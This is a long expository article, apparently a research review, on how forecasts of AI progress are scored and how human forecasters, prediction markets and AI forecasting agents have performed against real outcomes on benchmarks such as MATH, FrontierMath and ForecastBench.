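| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scoring methods did equally well on the middle estimate. Scoring against outcomes was slightly but significantly better on the full range, which included each person's 5th and 95th percentiles. That is a concern for AI risks, where the unlikely extremes often matter most.

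The experiment also tested the method under favorable conditions. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts had a target tied to reality. If two groups forecast the effects of AI in 2060 and each was paid for matching the other, neither would have such a target.

Karger and colleagues then asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged, and the researchers think the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. But convergence alone is weak evidence, because the teams were rewarded for it.

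In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, which asks forecasters to predict another team's forecast. Forecasters would learn within days how well they had predicted it, instead of waiting decades for an outcome. Karger et al. acknowledge that teams may agree because they share misconceptions.

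Intersubjective measures are simpler, since nobody has to predict another group's forecasts. A platform collects ordinary forecasts and measures how far each one is from the crowd's. Mark Himmelstein, David Budescu and Emily Ho have studied this measure as a way to find skilled forecasters before questions resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank intersubjective measures second among five types of evidence about forecasting skill, behind scores based on outcomes but ahead of behavior on the platform, psychological tests and professional expertise.

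Full accuracy scoring, from Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, compares forecasts on resolved questions with the outcomes and forecasts on open questions with the crowd forecast, so an organizer can use all of a person's forecasts. But if 10 of a tournament's 50 questions have resolved, four fifths of the evidence about a forecaster comes from agreement with the crowd.

### Does matching a crowd breed herding?

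Paying people for agreement can reward the behavior that a warning system needs to avoid. Suppose the crowd gives an AI development a 4% chance, but an engineer has private evidence that justifies 60%. The table shows the squared error (lower is better) when the platform scores forecasts against different targets.

| Target | Engineer enters 60% | Copier enters 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Today's crowd (4%) | 0.314 | 0 |
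| A separate panel that lacks the evidence (6%) | 0.292 | 0.0004 |
| Next year's crowd, if the evidence is still secret (4%) | 0.314 | 0 |
| Next year's crowd, if the evidence has become public (60%) | 0 | 0.314 |

A separate panel prevents people from copying a displayed number, but they can still guess the conventional view. Karger and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen's theoretical result that paying people to agree draws out only what they all know. They acknowledge that someone who had read an untranslated article would do best to ignore it if the other team probably hadn't seen it. They address this by using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

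That works for obscure public information but not for secrets. If each person has a 0.1% chance of learning what the engineer knows, there is a 95% chance that none of the 50 will learn it. The engineer would then do best by entering about 7%, and the organizer would learn almost nothing from that.

A later crowd is a better target, because news can reach it in the meantime. The engineer's best entry depends on the chance, c, that the evidence becomes public before the comparison:

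Best entry = 4% + 56% × c

If c is 25%, the engineer should enter 18%. The rule still rewards shading, and rewards it most when the evidence is hardest for others to get. But it also gives the engineer a reason to publish the evidence, since others would then move toward 60%, whereas a tournament gives forecasters a reason to withhold information. The danger is that the rule would also reward a persuasive but false claim if the crowd still believed it a year later.

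### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine a later crowd with Hanson's rule. People take turns to update a shared forecast, and each sees all the earlier ones. After every turn, the market has a small chance of ending. The last person's forecast, r, then stands in for the outcome, and someone who moved the forecast from p to q earns

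r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If someone moves the forecast from 20% to 50% and it ends at 60%, they earn 0.36. If it ends back at 20%, they lose 0.19. The main advantage over reciprocal scoring is that copying the starting forecast earns nothing, even if everybody does it.

The last *k* forecasters could influence the final forecast too easily, so they receive a flat fee. Everyone else has at least *k* people after them, whose evidence should outweigh any attempt to mislead. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if *k* is large enough.

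The number of later forecasters needed depends on the quality of the evidence. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, their formula requires 45 later forecasters to guarantee that someone who makes a false report can expect it to move the final forecast by no more than one percentage point. The guarantee is conservative, but several of the AI questions described earlier had only 14 to 22 forecasters in total.

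The proof also assumes that people share the same starting beliefs, reason perfectly and have independent evidence about the answer. These assumptions matter most for someone with surprising information. In theory, when the engineer raises the forecast from 4% to 60%, everyone infers that the engineer has strong evidence and takes it into account. In practice, the next few people might assume the engineer is confused and lower the forecast again. If it ended at 10%, the engineer would lose 0.52.

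Nobody knows how often this would happen. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is skeptical that an ordinary market could work if it paid out at its own final price, calling such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". The paper describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which organizers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market was right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected to be paid based on real outcomes, so its success is not evidence that self-resolving markets work.

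### Getting real outcomes sooner

Organizers can reduce their reliance on other people's opinions by asking about earlier events that bear on the distant one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* gives an example in which AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If it does, the chance of global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The overall forecast is therefore 27.5%, and the programming result would move it up to 45% or down to 10%, fifteen years before the growth question resolves.

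The platform can score the 2030 forecast against a real outcome. The link between programming and growth remains a matter of opinion, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring for such judgments. They also propose scoring explanations by how much they improve other people's forecasts:

Value of an explanation = (reader's squared error before) − (reader's squared error after)

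When an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 20% to 50%, its author gains 0.39 if the event happens and loses 0.21 if it doesn't. This is a market scoring rule for evidence instead of probabilities, since the author gains only by making other people more accurate. It would give the engineer a reason to explain a 60% forecast as well as enter it, but the author would still not get paid until the event resolves.

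## How forecasters responded to signs of AI progress

Many questions about AI benchmarks resolve within a year or two, so forecasters already have a track record. Since 2021, most of them have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, though there are important exceptions. It is hard to tell how much the scoring rules contributed to the errors, because many of the forecasts come from contests and surveys that closed long before the questions resolved.

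### Mathematics benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays skilled forecasters under a proper scoring rule. Its forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and the contest closed at the end of September.

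Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports the first results. The forecasters' largest error was on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. They expected the record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they expected a rise from 44% to 57.1%, but the actual score was 67.5% (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than forecast, but models improved more slowly than expected at recognizing deliberately distorted images.

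The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high if the question had resolved a day earlier. A forecast for a single date can therefore look too low or too high depending on when one company publishes a paper. The forecast for 2025 is better evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, since AI reached the predicted level three years early.

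Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a looser limit might have brought the MMLU result within the forecast range, but that the MATH result would almost certainly still have fallen outside it. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score without that limit. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

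*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several forecasts of the MATH and MMLU records in June 2023. The MATH record was 69.6%, and both records fell well within the distributions Steinhardt had published in July 2022. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of news, but the MMLU record was far outside their predicted range. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt points out that combining two methods already published would have given about 74%.

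Metaculus and Hypermind differ in scoring, software and users, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered. One participant suggested that Hypermind's traders were less informed and that seeing the current record anchored their forecasts too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and then in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

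According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. One of the four was about QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

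| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were yes/no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Baseline score would be −274 and the experts' −124, while a constant forecast of 50% would score 0. But the four questions are not independent evidence, because they all depended on rapid progress in language models.

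Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Forecasts about climate technology help explain why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air, but the experts' median was almost twice the superforecasters'. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI.

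Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but there was no good evidence that it beat the trend rule. The institute notes that both rules benefited from the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities.

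The tournament's forecasts were frozen before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, so their errors don't measure how promptly people update. Some forecasters did respond to earlier news. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first distribution for the 2024 MATH score had a 95th percentile of 55%, although the record had just reached 50%. They raised their forecast substantially by the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

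### Metaculus's AI tournament

Metaculus' Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which had cash prizes, let people update their forecasts for longer. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned its 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias toward fast or slow progress. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

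The prizes did not make the forecasts unusually accurate. The average log score when the questions closed was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. A score of 0 is no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Accuracy did not depend on how many people forecast or how far ahead they were forecasting. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before resolving, which is unusual for the site, and that time-averaged scores would have been fairer.

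In 2023, Metaculus analyzed all 152 of its resolved AI questions. It found that the crowd's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines but were less accurate on AI than on the site's other subjects.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

The survey that produced the accurate forecast of 40% on FrontierMath came from the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed how its 421 respondents did on this and four other benchmarks:

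| Benchmark | Record at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

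The forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too low on OSWorld, 20 points too low on Cybench, and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. The written explanations suggest that some people did not extend the existing trend on Cybench and that others expected companies to hold back high scores that would draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks.

People did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Their median probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for AI autonomy were 60%, 30% and 65%. OpenAI raised all three, so those forecasts have an average Brier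 score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

The respondents were an unusual group of forecasters. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This probably made them less cautious than other groups. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate.

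### Forecasts for 2026

In a more recent project, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and others every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the survey started in June 2025 and had completed three waves by that autumn, each on a different theme. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened:

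| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
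| Share of work tasks done with AI by end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Around January 2025, the AI Digest's respondents gave a median FrontierMath forecast of 40% for the end of that year. Seven months later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and was still among the more optimistic panelists. Todd had more information and was forecasting for a date a year later, but the forecast was lower and much less accurate. Accuracy seems to have depended more on who took part than on how recently they forecast.

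Todd gives two reasons for the errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast halfway between the new trend and a return to the old one. Todd also treated gains as additive, although a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. If the chance were the same every year, that would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem that month, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

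The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's survey, made ten forecasts in January 2026 and scored them in August in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI was passing milestones 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, with several systems earning perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, while progress in organizing events and making videos was roughly on schedule. Several people had called the forecasts too optimistic in January. Cotra also notes that easily specified milestones tend to be easier for AI.

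Some well-known people made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one hit and four misses among five settled public predictions. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. The two results are compatible because a prediction that comes true a year late still misses a strict deadline. The Ledger also selects the most attention-getting predictions, so it can't show how accurate company leaders usually are.

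### Before, with or after the news

These records compare forecasts with outcomes, but early warning also depends on when forecasts moved. The largest recorded shift was in forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the expected date on Metaculus moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) recorded a date about ten years away on 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4 came out.

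The 26-year shift partly reflects how sensitive a distant median date is to small changes in belief. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, a median of 2057 implies about a 17% chance by October 2031, so the shift amounts to raising that chance from 17% to 50%. This is still a big update, but because the readings are a year apart, we can't tell whether it came in jumps after each release or gradually in between.

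Researchers also moved their forecasts earlier. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a 2023 survey, they estimated that machines would outperform people at every task 13 years sooner than respondents to a similar survey had estimated in 2022. The 2022 survey took place months before ChatGPT's release, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 soon did things its respondents had placed years away. A 2016 survey of 352 experts did much better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews one set of its predictions and finds that the experts were wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected AI to master by the time of the review.

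On Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, the price fell from 69% when 142 people had traded to 51% with 206 traders, 44% with 294 and 38% with 318. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced a similar result.

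The price had moved away from the outcome. The passage of time can't explain this, because the contest had a fixed date and AI could not win early. Traders may have had good reasons for doubt, but the price did not reflect what people inside the two companies may have known. On a platform with time-averaged scores, a forecaster who stayed at 69% would have earned 86 more Baseline points per day than one who followed the crowd down to 38%.

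The medals also illustrate that a dramatic event may justify only a small change in forecasts. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved before. A forecaster who sharply raised all their AI forecasts that day might have been responding to publicity.

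Other signs of progress barely changed forecasts on related questions. In 2022, after AI scores on the MATH benchmark jumped, one reader of Steinhardt's results noticed that Metaculus's predicted date for an AI winning a math Olympiad gold medal had hardly moved, and wondered whether too few people were forecasting on the question. AI systems reached gold-medal scores three years later.

Private information sometimes reaches forecasting platforms before it reaches the news. Manifold Markets' *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a user who, on 20 May 2023, opened three markets on whether another well-known statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The user apparently already knew about the statement that leading researchers published ten days later.

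A participant in both Hypermind's contest and the persuasion tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public and chose not to forecast on that question. Some readers replied that prediction markets should welcome inside information, while others said that confidentiality agreements forbid using it. Better scoring can do little to resolve this conflict, since entering an accurate forecast can itself break a promise of confidentiality.

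Even if forecasters update often, they may have very little time to respond to rapid progress. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, in March 2026, when leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. An annual survey could have missed the entire rise, while a monthly survey that included the benchmark each time would have had about seven chances to detect it.

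### Why so many forecasts were too low

The main records differ in ways that limit what they can reveal about scoring:

| Forecasts | Reward | When people could update | Could they see others' forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Prizes under a proper scoring rule | August and September 2021 | Yes, the median |
| Persuasion tournament | Accuracy and persuasive explanations | June to October 2022 | Yes, within groups |
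| Metaculus tournament | Prizes for accuracy | Until each question closed, often a year early | Yes, after any hidden period |
| AI Digest survey | A ranking | Around the start of 2025 | Unclear |
| Manifold | Play-money profits | Until the market closed | Yes, the price |

Slow updating can't explain most of the misses, because forecasters could not update in the months that mattered. It is still a plausible cause on questions that stay open, and earlier research found that forecasters underreact to news. Todd's habit of forecasting halfway between an old and a new trend can be honest, though it looks like underreaction, because a median between the two is reasonable if they seem equally likely. Reporting only the midpoint would be a mistake, because it leaves out the warning that the faster trend has a 50% chance.

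**Herding** is also hard to establish. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% as they talked during the persuasion tournament, while the experts' rose by 35%. The superforecasters were also less accurate than the experts on AI benchmarks, which is consistent with their having talked one another into caution.

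But their first MATH forecasts, made before any discussion, were far too low, and discussion coincided with an improvement. Researchers in the 2024 survey, whose median was 2054, went wrong without seeing a crowd forecast. Metaculus, which does show its crowd forecast, did better than Hypermind and the tournament in Steinhardt's comparison. Herding may have made some errors worse, but people also underestimated AI without it.

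There is more support for the explanation that forecasters **extrapolated from base rates**, such as how rarely dramatic change happens. Superforecasters learned their skill mostly on world politics, where most questions end without dramatic change. They expected less change than the experts did, which worked for climate technology and failed for AI. But the Cybench error came partly from people who did not extend the existing trend, and trend extrapolation did about as well as the crowd in the tournament. The problem seems to be which trend forecasters extended, or what they compared AI with, more than extrapolation itself.

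In 2021, only two or three models had been tested on the MATH benchmark, and they had scored under 15%. A forecaster who relied on that short history would have expected slow progress, but looking at other new benchmarks might have turned up Lambada, a language test on which the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. One of Steinhardt's readers suggested this comparison afterward and thought it should have led to a much wider distribution.

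Reasoning about the technology can also help. In August 2021, the month Hypermind's contest opened, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story about how AI would develop up to 2026. Collier (2026) interviewed him about the results in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted large revenue in 2023, US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI assistants that work through long chains of notes. He wrongly predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an end to the chip shortage.

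Kokotajlo made forecasts by asking at each stage what the obvious next step would be. These forecasts were better than most, but no one scored them at the time, and people remember successful forecasts better than failed ones. Kokotajlo also admits to some luck with the exact years.

Question wording caused many problems, though it does not explain why forecasts were consistently low. On the betting site Polymarket, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* depended on whether two specific AI challenges declared a winner. Shares in Yes sold for a tenth of a cent, although two companies' models reached gold-medal level that year. A Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved No because it required a model already available to the public. Either price would have misled anyone who took it as a sign of AI's mathematical ability.

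The question of whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion could not be resolved, because the company removed the category. Even a question that resolves cleanly can mislead readers. The expert panel asked people what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert answered 23%. An expert who was certain that about a quarter of the panel would choose that description could give this answer, however likely they thought the scenario was. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed its report's wording after critics objected that it presented the figure as a plain probability.

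Selection probably exaggerates the pattern too, because people write about surprises. Prieto's 69 questions showed no overall bias, and *The knowability of the future*, a study of about a million resolved contracts on four prediction markets, found their prices generally well calibrated. But prices can be well calibrated across a million contracts and still be too low on a few dozen AI questions that all depend on the same trend.

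The choice of trend and the choice of forecasters seem to explain more of the forecasting errors than herding does. Slow updating remains largely untested as an explanation. Nothing in the record shows that a particular scoring rule made AI forecasts too low, and a proper rule would not be expected to do so. A proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, even if they mistakenly believe progress will be slow.

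### A test that would isolate scoring

Two comparisons come close to testing scoring rules. Steinhardt compared Metaculus with Hypermind on the same benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy (2023) notes that Hypermind also ran the questions from Metaculus's AI tournament in parallel. Anyone with both sets of forecasts could check which crowd moved first after each announcement. But people chose their own platform, and the platforms differ in much more than scoring, so the result would show only which platform as a whole worked better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares crowd forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions before and after ChatGPT's launch, but it looks for the influence of AI's own forecasts and does not compare scoring rules.

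A researcher could use Metaculus's timestamps to measure how quickly people updated on AI questions before and after the site changed its scoring in November 2023 and March 2024. Comparing AI questions with questions on other subjects would help account for changes in the site's users. It would not fully isolate the effect of scoring, because AI news also became more frequent and dramatic over the same period.

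An experiment would be more convincing. Organizers could randomly assign people to different scoring rules on AI questions, as the Good Judgment Project did with markets. One group could get a plain time-averaged score, another a Peer score with prizes, and a third Hanson's market scoring rule. Half of each group would see the crowd forecast. Everyone would have the same questions, news and software.

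The organizers would then measure how far each group had moved toward its eventual forecast one day after each major announcement. If the news takes every group from 20% to 50% within a month, a group at 35% after one day has made half the move, and a group at 26% has made a fifth. The organizers would also measure how far each group had moved in the week before the announcement, which would show whether a rule leads forecasters to reveal information that is not yet public.

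Such an experiment would need to run for a long time, because it would have to cover dozens of announcements of different kinds. A benchmark record is only one event, even if thousands of forecasters respond to it, and a rule that speeds up responses to an expected result might not speed up responses to a surprise. Each of the six groups would also need enough people to form a reliable crowd forecast. The organizers would have to choose the questions in advance, because questions added after a record had fallen would test how quickly people notice news that everyone is already discussing.

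## AI systems as forecasters

AI agents, which are language models that can search the news and enter forecasts on their own, can check every question every day, and one company can run hundreds of them. They could do much of the monitoring an early-warning system needs if they are accurate and update their forecasts when the news changes.

### Accuracy against people

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which bots compete with ten experienced forecasters it calls Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, using a head-to-head score. This works like a Peer score between the two teams, so 0 means they did equally well.

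| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes/no question, a score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome a 45% probability when the Pros gave it 55%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to the bots giving it 54.9% against the same 55%. The summer gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

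In the spring comparison, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better on numerical questions and worse on yes/no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small.

Results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, are similar. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected that AI would catch up in November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and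 forecasting platforms.

Superforecasters last entered forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the benchmark has to adjust for differences in question difficulty when it compares them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this sets AI systems that keep improving against a human baseline that doesn't change. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for the autumn.

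In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on one leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led on 20 August 2026 and that agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting agents. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these specialized systems.

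Claims about an AI system's accuracy are less trustworthy when it was tested on questions that had already resolved. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* rejects several claims of superhuman accuracy because the systems may have had access to the answers. Limiting a search by date doesn't reliably prevent this. In one test, an agent searched for pages published by 30 January 2026 and found one, dated 9 January, that listed the medalists of an Olympic ski race held in February.

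Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how likely a cyberattack is if a company releases a certain model. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but would not guess how good current systems are.

### What a visible price is worth

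ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question, recorded ten days before forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions to measure how much seeing the price helps. The scores below use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

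| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the benchmark's own models scored barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Giving them the price raised their score by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher still if they had submitted it unchanged.

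Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each was significantly more accurate than the market if tested alone. The superforecasters had seen the market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

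A high score on market questions doesn't show that a system could have produced the forecast without people, because the system may mostly be repeating the market price. If so, its forecast gives no warning to anyone who can already see the market. Close agreement with the market doesn't prove copying, however. One leading entry was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts, but half of all the market questions had prices below 5% or above 95%, where independent forecasters would often agree.

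Benchmarks guard against copying in several ways:

- ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Someone who submitted that price would get an adjusted score of exactly zero. Participants see only the older price, which is slightly less accurate.
- ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the price, which measures the benefit directly. Outside teams don't have to do the same.
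- Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots and mainly uses spot scores. But bots can search the web, where a betting site may have a price for the same event.
- FutureSim, a simulation described below, gives agents a closed archive of news articles and no access to the live web.

Even the last method isn't airtight, since a news article can quote a market price. It does remove the easiest shortcut.

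### Do agents update promptly?

ForecastBench's market questions and Metaculus's spot scores both measure a forecast at one moment. Metaculus says its usual bot tournaments do not require updating. We can therefore learn little from the evidence of parity about how quickly an agent would respond to a new capability signal.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents' forecasting by replaying the news. The agents start on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions that resolve between January and March 2026, after the models' training data ends. An agent can search past articles, enter or revise forecasts, and move to the next day, when new articles arrive and some questions resolve.

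The questions have no list of possible answers, so the agent names up to five and gives each a probability. Its score on one question is

Brier skill = 1 − (1 − p)² − (sum of the squared probabilities of wrong answers)

where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. A perfect forecast scores 1, no forecast scores 0 and complete confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. For the question of who would win the 2026 Super Bowl, an agent that gave 55% to the Seattle Seahawks, who won, 25% to the Chiefs and 10% to the 49ers would score 0.725. One that gave the Seahawks only 15% and the Chiefs 55%, with the rest on two other teams, would score −0.075.

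The simulation also averages this score over the days each question is open:

Time-weighted score = 100 × Σ over questions [(1/T) × Σ over days (Brier skill that day)]

Here T is the number of days the question is open, and days before the first forecast count as 0. If an agent holds the worse Super Bowl forecast for six days of a ten-day question and then switches to the better one, it scores 24.5. Switching a day sooner would have added 8 points.

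When several agents compete, a peer-relative score subtracts the other agents' average Brier skill from each agent's own. The Peer score does the same with log scores.

Honest agents never gain by waiting under the single-agent rule, because the expected Brier skill of an honest forecast is the sum of its squared probabilities, which can't be negative. But in early runs, DeepSeek's and Qwen's models entered forecasts on the first day and then moved the calendar forward without updating them, so the researchers added instructions to update. GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates of the five models in the main test.

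GPT 5.5 did best, ranking the right answer first on 25% of questions. Its forecasts improved as news arrived, but it got 31% right when the researchers asked it each question afresh one day before resolution. Its earlier forecasts seem to have held it back, although starting afresh did not significantly improve its Brier skill.

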